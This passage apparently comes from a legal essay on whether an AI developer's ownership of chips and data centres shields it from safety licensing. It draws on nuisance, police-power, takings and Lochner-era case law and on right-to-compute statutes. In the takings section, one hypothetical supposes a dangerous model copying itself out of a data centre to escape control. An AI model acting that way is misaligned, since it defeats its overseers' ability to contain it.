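These rules usually make owners pay for the harm their dangerous activities cause and let them decide whether to go ahead. In *Boomer v Atlantic Cement* (1970), a cement plant covered its neighbours' land with dust. New York's highest court accepted that this was a nuisance but let the plant keep operating if it paid the neighbours $185,000, because the plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people. A dissenting judge complained that the court was "licensing a continuing wrong". English courts have traditionally been more willing to order owners to stop a nuisance, as they did with the confectioner.

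Making people pay for the damage they cause can still end an activity that isn't worth its cost. Ramakrishnan quotes an 1880 English case, *Powell v Fall*, in which sparks from a traction engine had burned a haystack. The court said that if the profits from a dangerous machine would not cover the damage, the machine was "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". By this standard, the company could train its model only if it could pay for what might happen. It couldn't pay for everyone's death, but it would never be held liable for that, because no court would survive to hear the case.

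So a judge applying only these rules would probably not stop the training in the licence case. The company would be at liberty to train the model, but a legislature could take that liberty away. Nuisance law may even help the regulator. Epstein, in *Property Rights, State of Nature Theory, and Environmental Protection* (2009), argues that working out what owners may do to their neighbours also helps show which restrictions a state can impose without paying compensation.

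Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability but thinks that lawsuits alone are inadequate and that the United States urgently needs regulation before models cause harm. One of his reasons is that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing dangers. The company in the licence case would have a motive not to commission the evaluators' report, because a victim's lawyer could use the 1 in 1,000 estimate to prove that the company knew about the risk. A regulator can remove that choice by refusing to consider an application without such a report.

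## The police power over dangerous trades and property

Each American state has a police power, a general power to regulate for health, safety, morals and welfare, so its legislature can forbid the training in the licence case even if no court would stop it. Congress has no such general power and has to rely on narrower ones, such as its power over interstate commerce. "Police" here has an older sense, which the English jurist William Blackstone used to mean the good order of a kingdom whose inhabitants behaved like "members of a well-governed family".

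American judges often defended the power with a maxim from Cicero, *salus populi suprema lex* (the people's welfare is the highest law). It justifies more government action than the maxim against injuring one's neighbours. Rodriguez (2024), in *The Police Power in Our Republic's First Century*, describes how the police power grew in the nineteenth century from righting particular wrongs to promoting the public good. Taken literally, Cicero's maxim would leave owners with no rights, since a government could do whatever it thought good for people. Rodriguez denies that Americans ever meant the power to be limitless. The framers of the early state constitutions wanted energetic governments, but they had just fought a king, and they also wanted to protect private property.

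### Gunpowder and a harbour line

In 1784, New York's legislature forbade people in part of New York City to keep more than 28 pounds of gunpowder in one place, and required them to divide it among four containers. A merchant who kept 30 pounds broke the law as soon as he stored it, even if it never caused any harm.

*Commonwealth v. Alger* (1851) extended the same reasoning from gunpowder to a much less dangerous use of property, a wharf. Cyrus Alger owned land on Boston harbour and built the wharf on the tidal flats in front of it. Part of the wharf crossed a line that the legislature had drawn around the harbour, and the state prosecuted him even though, according to VanHofwegen's summary of the case, the wharf did not obstruct navigation.

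Alger's defence was much like the company's, because he said that he owned the flats. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court agreed, tracing his title to a colonial ordinance of the 1640s that it said had given owners a real property right, not "a mere permissive indulgence" that the government could withdraw. But it ruled against him because, Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw held, all owners, however complete their title, hold property on the understanding that they may not use it to injure other people or the community. His examples in *Commonwealth v. Alger* include storing gunpowder near homes, putting up wooden buildings in crowded areas and carrying on noxious trades. The state owed Alger no compensation because it had restrained a harmful use of the flats and had not taken them for itself.

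Shaw also had to explain why the state could punish a man whose wharf was in nobody's way. He thought a legislature could forbid an act that is harmless in itself if such acts tend to cause harm, partly to give everyone a definite rule to obey. If the law banned only "injurious" wharves, each owner would have to guess whether his own was too long. A legislature can also consider what would happen if everybody along the harbour built a wharf, whereas a judge in a nuisance case considers whether one particular wharf blocks the channel. In American law, the legislature decides which of many small risks must stop, a decision that Nozick could find nobody entitled to make in a world without a state.

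The state may also require people to get permission before doing something dangerous. In the 1892 Massachusetts case *Commonwealth v. Parks* (Counsel Stack), the court upheld a rule against blasting rocks with gunpowder without written consent. It reasoned that if a town may ban an activity altogether, it may also ban it for anyone who lacks permission. A person who blasted without consent broke the rule even if he was careful and no stone left his field. The regulator in the licence case applies the same kind of rule to a far greater danger.

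The *Slaughter-House Cases* (1873) concerned a more suspicious use of the power, a Louisiana law that gave one company the exclusive right to run slaughterhouses around New Orleans for 25 years. Other butchers could still work, but only on the company's premises and for a fee. The US Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four, quoting an older list of trades that a state could banish from crowded places, which included slaughterhouses and gunpowder stores. Justice Stephen Field dissented because of the monopoly, though he had no objection to moving the slaughtering downstream of the city or inspecting the animals. His objection would apply to a licensing law that let only one favoured AI developer train large models, but not to a law that applied the same safety test to everyone.

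### How regulated was early America?

*The People's Welfare* (Novak, 1996) shows that rules like these were ordinary in early America, documenting regulation of public safety, the economy, public property, morality and public health. The bookseller Powell's says the book draws on more than a thousand court cases and covers fire rules, inspection and licensing, marketplaces and sanitary codes. Between the Revolution and the Civil War, state and local governments controlled the quality of products and the sale of alcohol. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation's summary, Novak concludes that the country never moved from a laissez-faire past to a regulated present, because "laissez-faire never existed".

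Novak's evidence seriously weakens the claim that licensing AI would break with an American tradition of letting owners do as they like. It doesn't show that the old rules were wise or just, since the same governments policed prostitution and drunkenness. John remarks in *Regulatory History by the Book* that Novak is a historian who now teaches law and, like many law professors, makes claims about what ought to happen that might influence courts. But the old rules existed whatever his aims, and they make it hard to argue that American ownership originally included a freedom from safety rules made in advance.

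### When must the state pay?

Even when a state may forbid a use of property, it might still have to pay the owner for the loss. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Taking a field to build a road is the simplest case. It is much harder to decide when a rule about what the owner may do with the field also counts as a taking.

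The Supreme Court at first hardly ever treated a regulation as a taking, at least when the legislature was preventing harm. Peter Mugler had built a brewery in Kansas before the state banned alcohol, and the ban cut its value from about $10,000 to $2,500. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Court held that stopping a use the legislature has validly declared harmful is not a taking. The result in *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915) was harsher. J. C. Hadacheck had bought land outside Los Angeles for its clay and made bricks there. The city grew until it surrounded him, then banned brickmaking in the area. By his account, the land was worth about $800,000 for making bricks and about $60,000 for anything else. Rothbard would have let him continue because he was there first, but the Court upheld the ban and awarded him nothing.

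In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), it was unclear who was harming whom. Cedar rust is a fungus that does little harm to red cedars but ruins nearby apple trees, and Virginia ordered owners to cut down infected cedars within two miles of an orchard. The Millers could keep the wood and received $100 for the cost of felling their cedars, but nothing for the resulting loss in their land's value. The Supreme Court said that the state had to either let the cedars ruin the orchards or step in, and that it could save the apple trees because they mattered more to the public.

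The main early exception was *Pennsylvania Coal v. Mahon* (1922). A coal company had sold the surface of some land but kept the right to mine underneath, and the buyer had agreed to bear the risk that the ground would sink. Pennsylvania then banned mining that would make houses subside. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes held that a regulation becomes a taking if it "goes too far", and that this one did. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that the state was only preventing a dangerous use. An AI company would want to cite Holmes, but an earlier owner of the land above that mine had accepted the danger in the deed. The woman in the licence case has made no such agreement and has not bought anything at a discount in exchange for bearing a risk. The Supreme Court also upheld a similar Pennsylvania law in 1987, by five votes to four.

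Holmes gave no test for when a regulation goes too far. The modern test comes from *Penn Central* (1978), in which New York City refused to let the owners of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains that courts ask how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset reasonable expectations behind the investment, and whether the government's action had the "character" of an ordinary seizure of property. Musser, a law student who used to research AI policy, acknowledges that the meaning of the last factor is often unclear. The terminal's owners lost because they could still run the station at a profit.

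A stricter rule applies when a regulation leaves land with no economic use. David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront plots in South Carolina, and two years later the state banned building on them. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a total loss like this requires compensation, unless existing nuisance or property law already prohibited the use. Justice Antonin Scalia gave an example of the exception that fits the licence case well. If the owner of a nuclear power plant discovers that it stands on an earthquake fault, the state can order him to remove it without compensating him, even though the plant has hurt nobody and the earthquake might not come for centuries.

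### Refusing a licence, capping chips and seizing a data centre

The company in the licence case would almost certainly get no compensation for the refusal. It can still rent out its chips, sell them or train a safer model, so the chips haven't lost all their value and the regulator doesn't need the exception in *Lucas*. Under *Penn Central*, the company might show that it lost a great deal of money, though probably a smaller share of its property's value than Hadacheck lost. If it bought the chips before the licensing law passed, it could also argue that it hadn't expected the law. But a court would weigh these points against the law's purpose of preventing everyone's death, and judges have denied compensation for much weaker reasons.

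A cap on how much computing a developer may use for a single training run would be even easier to defend, because the same chips could do other work. If a law instead made a developer leave half its chips idle, the developer might claim a total loss of the idle half. But courts usually look at the whole property, as they did with the terminal and the airspace above it, and on that view the developer has lost half, a smaller share than Mugler lost.

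Chips lose value as they age, which makes the cap harder to judge. In 2002, the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, partly because the land would recover its value when the ban ended. But if a chip is useful for five years, sitting idle for 32 months would use up more than half of its working life. On the other hand, Scalia wrote in *Lucas* that owners of goods, unlike owners of land, should expect that new rules might make their property worthless.

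Seizing the data centre is different, because the government would then have the property itself. In 1943 the federal government took over coal mines to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court later made it compensate one of the owners for losses while it was in charge. In 2015 the court applied the same strict rule to goods, holding that officials couldn't make farmers hand over part of their raisin crop without payment. A government that took over a data centre to train its own models would therefore owe the owner the market value, however good its reasons.

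The answer might change in an emergency, when, as Musser notes, governments don't always have to compensate owners for property they take. In 1941 the US Army blew up oil depots in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese, and the Supreme Court ruled that the oil companies had no right to payment for the ruined buildings. If a dangerous model were copying itself out of a data centre and soldiers destroyed the machines to stop it, the owner would have a similarly weak claim. The owner would have a stronger claim if officials kept the machines merely because they feared this might happen some day.

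An owner who wins a takings claim normally receives money, not permission to continue the restricted activity. A developer that won would still have no licence to train its model, so the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause is not enough to support its claim that it may train the model because it owns the machines.

### Training data and xAI's lawsuit

Forcing a developer to disclose its training data raises a different problem, because publishing a secret can destroy its value even if the company's physical property is untouched. The leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), concerned a law that required pesticide makers to give the Environmental Protection Agency their research data before they could sell a product. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property. It also held that if the agency had promised to keep a company's data secret, it had to compensate the company for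 using the data to approve a rival's pesticide.

This matters more to AI companies than to most businesses. Musser points out that they can often protect their work only as trade secrets, since a model's weights have no human author to claim copyright and patents don't cover abstract ideas. Unlike a patent, a trade secret loses its protection once it is published.

Elon Musk's company xAI has used this argument against a California statute, AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The statute requires developers of publicly available generative AI models released since 2022 to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the data's sources, whether the data contain copyrighted material and how the developer cleaned them. According to Goodwin (2026), xAI claims that the statute takes its trade secrets without compensation by making it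 publish them. xAI also objects that the statute forces it to speak and is too vague.

Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that a summary of training data gives away anything valuable. If xAI has invented a clever filtering method, it can say that it filters its data without revealing how. xAI also says it had no reason to expect such a rule. Hattingh answers that California already requires disclosures about cleaning products and cookware, and that nobody had promised to protect summaries of training data. He concedes that xAI has a better argument about older models, because a company can't now decide to stay out of a market it entered in 2022. Jones Walker, a law firm, also thinks the law's application to older models is worth watching, but points out that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries without apparent difficulty.

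Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4 to suspend the statute while the case continues. He accepted that information about datasets could in principle be a trade secret, but xAI had described the AI industry in general terms and never identified what was distinctive about its own data (PPC Land, 2026). xAI, now called SpaceXAI, appealed. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the appeal judges appeared sceptical at a hearing on November 18. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that they had not published a decision by November 28. The duty to disclose remains in force.

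The appeal judges are deciding only whether to suspend the statute for now, so they may not settle the takings claim. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes the free-speech claim as more dangerous to other disclosure laws. A more detailed disclosure rule could still be a taking. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a federal appeal court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have made tobacco companies reveal their ingredients, though the two judges in the majority disagreed about why. According to Musser, this is the only time a court has thrown out a whole statute for taking trade secrets, and it did so because the statute gave the companies no way to claim compensation.

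A licensing regulator can avoid most of this trouble. It needs to see the company's data and test results but doesn't have to publish them, and a secret that only the regulator knows keeps most of its value. If the regulator might have to publish the information later, Musser advises legislators not to promise secrecy. Some scholars, however, think it unconstitutional to make a company give up its secrets in return for a licence.

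### Epstein's narrower police power

Richard Epstein would give legislatures much less room. In his 1985 book *Takings*, he argues that a state has no greater rights against an owner than the citizens it represents have, so the police power extends only to preventing wrongs that a private person could sue over. The state may go further for a public purpose, but it must compensate the owner, sometimes through benefits he receives from the same rule. But in his later essay on the environment, he says that "cautious legislative intervention" can improve on judge-made rules, so long as a constitution guards against uncompensated takings.

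Epstein has a good reason for wanting a limit that the legislature does not control. A legislature that can avoid paying compensation by declaring a use harmful will be tempted to do so often. Mugler's brewery is a fair example, because his customers chose to drink and it is hard to say which neighbour could have sued him. The Supreme Court came close to Epstein's view in *Lucas*, but only for land that a regulation has made worthless.

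One reply is that Epstein's limit doesn't describe the power Americans created. Rodriguez says the police power belongs to the state constitutions and does not get its content from the common law, the rules judges develop in lawsuits. Holmes, then a Massachusetts judge, wrote in the 1892 blasting decision that a legislature may widen or narrow what counts as a nuisance. In *Miller v. Schoene*, the Supreme Court saw no need to decide whether infected cedars were a nuisance at common law.

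Epstein could answer that the judges were wrong, so the better reply is that people can't always sue over wrongs done to them, as with traffic fumes and many public nuisances. The rules that keep such cases out of court don't mean that the victims have no complaint. If the police power covered only harms that people could sue over, a danger would become harder to regulate as it spread to more people.

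Epstein's limit might not help the company. If its model injured the woman, she could sue, so the police power as he defines it extends to preventing that injury. The company would have to argue that the state may act only when a court would already grant her an injunction, and a 1 in 1,000 chance is probably too low for that. But under that rule, a city would have to pay a merchant to move gunpowder out of a crowded street unless an explosion was highly probable. Epstein's objection is much stronger against a law that refused licences in order to protect illustrators from competition, since nobody can sue a rival for selling a cheaper picture.

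## Lochner and the weak protection of economic liberty in American law

A state legislature can use its police power to forbid the training in the licence case unless the US Constitution prevents it. A developer would probably look first for protection in the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars states from depriving anyone of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". Although this clause seems to require only a fair procedure, from 1897 to 1937 the Supreme Court also used it to strike down business laws it considered unreasonable, which gave companies something close to the immunity a developer needs.

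The New Orleans butchers in the *Slaughter-House Cases* had relied mainly on the clause of the Fourteenth Amendment that protects the "privileges or immunities" of citizens. The majority interpreted it so narrowly that it became almost useless, so lawyers turned to the due process clause instead. In *Allgeyer v. Louisiana* (1897), a firm had insured its cotton with a New York company that had no permission to do business in Louisiana. The Court ruled for the firm, holding that liberty includes the freedom to pursue any lawful occupation and to make the contracts it requires.

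### The bakers' hours

Joseph Lochner owned a bakery in Utica, New York. A state law barred bakery employees from working more than 60 hours a week or 10 hours a day, even if they wanted the extra money, and Lochner was fined $50 for his second offence. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four in *Lochner v. New York* (1905).

Justice Rufus Peckham, writing for the majority, accepted the police power but thought it must have a limit, or a legislature could pass anything by calling it a health law. He thought the restriction on bakers' hours failed as a labour law because bakers were as intelligent as other workers and could look after themselves. He thought it also failed as a health law because baking was not especially unhealthy. Almost every job affects health a little, he argued, and if that were enough, a state could limit the hours of bank clerks whose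 offices get no sun. He saw no connection between a baker's hours and the cleanliness of his bread, and he suspected that the legislature had a motive other than health.

Peckham did not object to the rest of the bakery law. It required drains, washrooms and eight-foot ceilings, banned all domestic animals except cats from the rooms where bakers stored flour, and let inspectors order alterations. He said these rules "may be wise and valid regulations". He also accepted the Court's earlier decisions upholding compulsory vaccination and an eight-hour day for miners.

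The company in the licence case would therefore probably lose even under *Lochner*. Peckham thought that long hours in a bakery affected only the bakers, who had agreed to work them, but the woman who objects to her 0.1% chance of death hasn't agreed to that risk. His remark that "some small amount of unhealthiness" doesn't justify interference probably wouldn't help the company, because he was rejecting a reason that would apply to nearly every job, and a risk of killing everyone is present in very few. Peckham also cited with approval several state decisions that had struck down licensing laws for horseshoers. The judges in those cases thought that shoeing horses posed no particular danger to the public, so their decisions might help a company that needed a licence to write accounting software, but probably not one that needed a licence to build a system that could kill everyone.

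### Two ways to disagree with Lochner

Justice John Marshall Harlan, writing for three of the dissenters, agreed that the Constitution protects liberty of contract. But he thought that anyone who attacks a law has to show that it plainly exceeds the legislature's power, and that courts should resolve any doubt in the law's favour. He cited a professor who wrote about workers' diseases and reported that night work deprived bakers of sleep and harmed their health. Another writer he cited said that bakers breathed flour dust and seldom lived past fifty, and that every baker in Marseille had succumbed to the plague in 1720. Harlan thought it was enough to uphold the law that people could honestly disagree about whether ten hours was the right limit, and he didn't claim that the evidence settled the question.

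Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, in a dissent that no other justice joined, said that the majority had relied on an economic theory that much of the country rejected. "The 14th Amendment does not enact Mr. Herbert Spencer's Social Statics," he wrote, referring to a book in which the English philosopher argued that people should be free to do as they liked if they left others the same freedom. Holmes noted that states had long limited this freedom by restricting Sunday trading and high interest rates. He thought a constitution was for people with fundamentally different views, and would strike down an economic law only if any rational and fair person would have to admit that it infringed fundamental principles.

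Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, and under Harlan's approach that disagreement favors the regulator. He would still look for a real connection between the rule and the danger. Holmes asked for less, and might have let a state restrict AI simply because most of its voters disliked it.

### How the Court gave up liberty of contract

After milk prices fell below farmers' costs during the Depression, New York set a minimum retail price of nine cents a quart. Leo Nebbia, a grocer in Rochester, sold two quarts and a five-cent loaf of bread for 18 cents, in effect giving the bread away. In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. It held that due process requires only that a law not be arbitrary and that its methods have a "real and substantial relation" to its purpose. New York could easily show this because a committee had studied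 the problem for almost a year and heard 254 witnesses.

Justice Owen Roberts also said in *Nebbia* that nobody has a constitutional liberty to run a business in a way that injures the public at large. This is nearly a direct answer to the company in the licence case, but Roberts was writing about milk prices and didn't discuss injuries that might never happen.

Three years later, the U.S. Supreme Court abandoned liberty of contract as a serious limit on labour laws. Elsie Parrish, a hotel chambermaid in Washington State, sued for the difference between her pay and the state's minimum wage for women, $14.50 for a 48-hour week. She won five to four in *West Coast Hotel Co. v. Parrish* (1937), which overruled a 1923 decision against minimum wages. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote in his opinion that the Constitution "does not speak of freedom of contract" but of liberty, which he thought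 was compatible with reasonable regulation (extract published by the National Constitution Center).

*United States v. Carolene Products* (1938) concerned a federal ban on shipping "filled milk", skimmed milk with added vegetable fat. The Court said it would presume that ordinary economic laws had a rational basis. In a footnote, it suggested that judges might be stricter about laws that restrict rights named in the Bill of Rights, interfere with voting or target minorities. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that wants courts to protect economic rights more strongly, says in *The Rational Basis Test* that the footnote made this lenient approach the main test for those rights. Libertarians can fairly ask why property gets so little protection when the Bill of Rights names it. The usual answer is that the Fifth Amendment requires governments to follow due process and pay for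 what they take, but doesn't say that owners may use their property as they like.

In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Court became even more lenient. Oklahoma had forbidden opticians to put old lenses into new frames without a prescription from an eye doctor or optometrist. Justice William Douglas admitted that this might be "needless" and "wasteful" in many cases, but said the legislature "might have concluded" that prescriptions were necessary often enough, or that more eye examinations would help detect disease. He didn't ask whether it had actually reached either conclusion. A FindLaw summary says the decision gave states broad power to regulate business. The Institute for Justice, a law firm, complains in a piece also titled *Williamson v. Lee Optical* that there was no evidence of a problem to correct, and that *Nebbia* had at least left challengers a chance to prove a law arbitrary.

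### The licence case under rational-basis review

The modern test is rational-basis review, under which an economic law stands if any conceivable legitimate reason supports it. If the company asked a federal court to strike down the licensing statute, a judge would have to answer four questions:

1. Which test applies? Strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling public interest and a narrowly tailored law, applies to laws that classify people by race or restrict speech because of its content. Training a model on one's own chips looks like ordinary business activity, so the lenient test applies unless the company can show that training is speech.
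2. Does the statute have a legitimate purpose? Preventing everyone's death clearly is one.
3. Could a legislator rationally think that licensing would help? Refusing a licence to a model that might kill everyone is an obvious way to lower the risk. The statute may also cover large models and ignore small ones, just as Oklahoma regulated opticians but exempted sellers of ready-made glasses.
4. Who has to prove it? The company must rule out every conceivable reason for the statute. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court said that a legislature may act on "rational speculation" without evidence.

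The company would lose, and would probably lose even if the evaluators had never written their report or had put the chance at 1 in 1 million. The test gives a sensible result in the licence case, but it isn't a good test of how much risk is acceptable, because it might well give the same result if a legislature required a licence to use a spreadsheet.

The company might do better to challenge the regulator's decision instead of the statute. American agencies generally have to give reasons for refusing a licence, and courts can set aside a refusal that has no evidence behind it. If the regulator had misread a risk of 1 in 1 million as 1 in 1,000, for example, the company would have a strong case. But the usual remedy is a new decision, which could still be a refusal.

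### Monks, eyebrows and the case for revival

Randy Barnett wants courts to protect economic liberty much more strongly. In *Restoring the Lost Constitution* (2004), he relies partly on the Ninth Amendment, which recognizes that people have rights the Constitution doesn't list. He argues that judges should presume people are free to act, and that the government should have to justify any restriction. Frazier makes a similar argument about AI.

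In *Rehabilitating Lochner* (2011), the legal historian David Bernstein defends the reputation of the Lochner-era decisions. He argues that the limit on bakers' hours suited large bakeries and unionised workers, who already had shorter hours, and threatened small competitors. Teaching American History's *Lochner v. New York* notes that the limit mostly affected small bakeries owned by Italian, French and Jewish immigrants. Bernstein also points to *Buchanan v. Warley* (1917), in which the Court struck down a Louisville ordinance that stopped white owners from selling homes to Black buyers on mostly white blocks. These are good reasons to doubt that the Court of that era protected only the rich, but they give less support to a company that can afford a frontier data centre.

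*St. Joseph Abbey v. Castille* (2013) is one of two recent decisions that have encouraged the movement to revive judicial protection of economic liberty. Monks at Saint Joseph Abbey in Louisiana wanted to sell the caskets they made, but state law allowed only licensed funeral directors to do so. A federal appeal court ruled for the monks. It held that protecting an industry from competition isn't by itself a legitimate purpose, and that judges don't have to accept nonsensical explanations for a law. Louisiana didn't require caskets for burials or set standards for them, so the law did nothing for health or safety. Another appeal court had upheld a similar Oklahoma law in 2004, and the Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement.

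*Patel v. Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation* (2015) concerned people who remove eyebrow hair with cotton thread. Texas required them to take 750 hours of training, and the state conceded that as many as 320 of those hours had nothing to do with threading. The Texas Supreme Court struck down the requirement under the state constitution, which it said forbids rules that are oppressively burdensome in light of their purpose. State courts can protect economic liberty more strongly than federal courts do, so an AI developer might have a better chance of overturning a regulation there.

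*Patel* might not protect an AI developer in Texas, though. In 2022 the same court refused to protect companies that made smokable hemp, holding that the state constitution didn't cover that work because Texas had long restricted cannabis. States have no such history of restricting AI training, but they have restricted gunpowder for centuries, and a court would have to decide whether AI training was similar enough for that history to count.

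Holmes's critics have had less success with *Lochner* itself. New Ideal's *Justice Holmes and the Empty Constitution (Part 1)* (2009), an essay from the Ayn Rand Institute, attacks his dissent in the case. A later introduction notes that a federal judge cited *Lochner* approvingly when he struck down coronavirus lockdowns, but concedes that Holmes's view still prevails. An appeals court vacated the ruling after the restrictions had ended.

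### Would a revival help a dangerous developer?

The monks and the eyebrow threaders won because the rules they challenged had little to do with any danger. Nobody thought the monks' caskets would endanger anyone. Barnett would still let states forbid acts that violate other people's rights and make reasonable rules in advance to prevent such violations. His presumption of liberty therefore doesn't clearly protect the company in the licence case, where the regulator has evidence of a danger to other people and refusing the licence directly reduces that danger.

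The company might lose even under strict scrutiny. It is hard to think of a more compelling interest than keeping everyone alive, and the refusal is narrow, covering only one model with one set of safeguards. The company would have to suggest a less restrictive way to remove the danger, such as closer monitoring, and the regulator would have to explain why that wouldn't be enough.

Reviving Lochner would make more difference in real disputes, where regulators don't have an agreed estimate of the risk. If judges made the government prove that a model was dangerous, a developer could win because the experts disagreed. Harlan would have resolved that doubt in favour of the law. His rule seems better when wrongly upholding a law delays a product and wrongly striking it down might kill everybody, although a legislature could abuse the rule by exaggerating the danger.

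The arguments for revival are much more useful to small developers facing licensing rules that protect established companies. Eight of the nine members of the Louisiana board that pursued the monks came from the funeral trade. If a state let the largest AI companies run its licensing board, and the board then required every start-up to buy an expensive audit unrelated to safety, *St. Joseph Abbey* would be a good case to cite.

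### What AI companies argue in court

AI companies have had many laws to challenge. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that American states enacted 159 AI laws in 2025 and another 109 by July 1, 2026. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of an AI Litigation Task Force to fight state laws that were not "minimally burdensome". Musk's xAI has brought three prominent suits since then, and the federal government joined one of them.

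| Lawsuit | What the law required or banned | Main constitutional claims |
|---|---|---|
| xAI against California (December 2025) | Developers must publish a summary of their training data | Taking of trade secrets, forced speech, vagueness |
| xAI against Colorado (April 2026) | Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems | Free speech, interstate commerce, vagueness, equal protection |
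| US government against Colorado (April 2026) | The same law | Equal protection |
| xAI against Minnesota (July 2026) | A ban on tools that make people in pictures look naked | Free speech |

None of these claims is based on liberty of contract or a general right to run a business. The takings claim against California comes closest to an argument from ownership, but it concerns secrets and compensation.

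The Colorado law covered AI systems that influence decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation. xAI accused the state of regulating business outside its borders, since the company has no offices in Colorado (Cahill, 2026, *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*). This argument is about which government may regulate, so it would not work against a federal licensing law. xAI's vagueness claim relies on the Due Process Clause, as Lochner did, but the objection is that the rules are unclear, so a legislature could answer it by writing clearer ones.

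The Justice Department argued that the law pushed companies to discriminate. In its announcement, it objected that the law required developers to prevent even unintentional differences in how their products affected people of different races and sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department had never intervened before in a case against a state AI law.

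xAI's free-speech claim is the more ambitious one. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that the company called developing a model an "expressive act". The footnote in *Carolene Products* helps explain why a company would argue this way, since a judge who accepts that a law restricts speech may apply a much stricter test than the one for business regulation. If courts agreed that all AI training was expression, a developer could get some of the protection that Barnett wants without anyone having to revive *Lochner*. But a licensing regulator who is worried that a model might kill people could reply that it is not trying to control what the model says.

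None of xAI's suits has yet established a constitutional right to build AI. Colorado repealed its law after industry pressure and legal challenges and replaced it with lighter disclosure rules for 2027, according to Frankel (2026), in *AI Reporter*. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which favours free enterprise, counts the case as the task force's first win, but the state legislature, not a court, removed the law. In Minnesota, a judge refused on September 4 to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that the judge did not discuss whether the free-speech claim was likely to succeed, and that xAI has appealed. Developers who want stronger protection for computing as an economic liberty have had more success with state legislatures, some of which have told courts to apply a stricter test.

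## Right-to-compute laws in the American states

Right-to-compute laws put the argument from ownership into statute by treating the freedom to use a computer as part of the right to own property. They require the government to justify any restriction on that freedom. Montana passed the first in April 2025, and no other state appears to have enacted one as of late November 2026.

### Montana's act

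The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) begins with a finding that the state constitution's rights to property and free expression include "a fundamental right to own and make use of technological tools". The act protects owning a thing and using it equally, whereas Hohfeld's distinction between claim-rights and liberties separates the two.

The section of Montana's constitution that protects property also protects people in "enjoying and defending their lives", and states that everyone has "corresponding responsibilities". If the woman who objects to her 0.1% chance of death lived in Montana, she could appeal to the same section as the company.

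The act protects "computational resources", defined as any tools or systems, digital or analogue, that help people compute, store, send or use information. The examples include hardware, algorithms and machine learning, so the definition covers both the company's chips and its model. Read literally, it also covers a filing cabinet, since that is an analogue tool for storing information. A company that rented its chips would have much the same protection, because the act covers people who use computers as well as those who own them.

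The main clause requires any restriction on owning or lawfully using these resources to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This is the language of strict scrutiny, which is far more demanding than the rational-basis review that courts normally apply to economic laws. The clause applies to laws, local ordinances, permits, conditions and tests.

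A compelling interest must be "of the highest order in protecting the public", and the government must have no less restrictive way to achieve it. The act gives four examples:

- making operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure write a risk policy
- dealing with deception and fraud
- protecting people from deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
- preventing or ending nuisances caused by data centres

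None of these involves a model that might kill people, but the list is open-ended. The preamble also notes that industry leaders have warned of "a high risk to public health and safety" from some uses of powerful computing.

The act's main clause is ambiguous. It describes the restrictions it covers with the words "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". This could mean that every restriction infringes those rights, or that a company must first show that a particular one does. On the second reading, the company would still have to prove that owning a data centre gives it a right to train a dangerous model, which is what it hoped the act would settle.

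The act also creates one safety duty. Anyone who lets AI control critical infrastructure, such as a power plant, must write a reasonable risk-management policy that takes account of a recognised standard. They don't have to write it until after they deploy the system. The duty applies only if the AI makes or strongly influences a "consequential decision", which the act doesn't define.

The Mackinac Center (2026), a free-market think tank in Michigan, praises Montana for also requiring a shutdown mechanism and an annual review. The act as passed contains neither, although an earlier version of its title mentioned "shutdown capabilities". The company in the licence case would have no duty under this part of the act, because it is training a model, not running a power plant.

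### Bills in other states

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an association of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses, writes bills for states to copy. Its *Right to Compute Act* closely follows Montana's law but leaves out the infrastructure duty. The bill's opening finding relies on property rights alone, and ALEC suggests that states put the law next to their rules on regulatory takings.

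The New Hampshire General Court's HB 1124, *Relative to the right to compute* (2026), added privacy to the rights said to include computing. The Ohio General Assembly's HB 392, the *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, differs more because it expressly protects developing and deploying AI as well as using it, but doesn't bind the legislature.

| | Rights it relies on | Who must justify restrictions | Duty for AI in critical infrastructure |
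|---|---|---|---|
| Montana SB 212 | Property and expression | State and local government | A reasonable policy, after deployment |
| ALEC model | Property, with expression added in the main clause | State and local government | None |
| New Hampshire HB 1124 | Property, expression and privacy | State and local government | None |
| Ohio HB 392 | None named | State agencies and local governments, but not the legislature | A policy that meets a recognised standard, before or soon after deployment |

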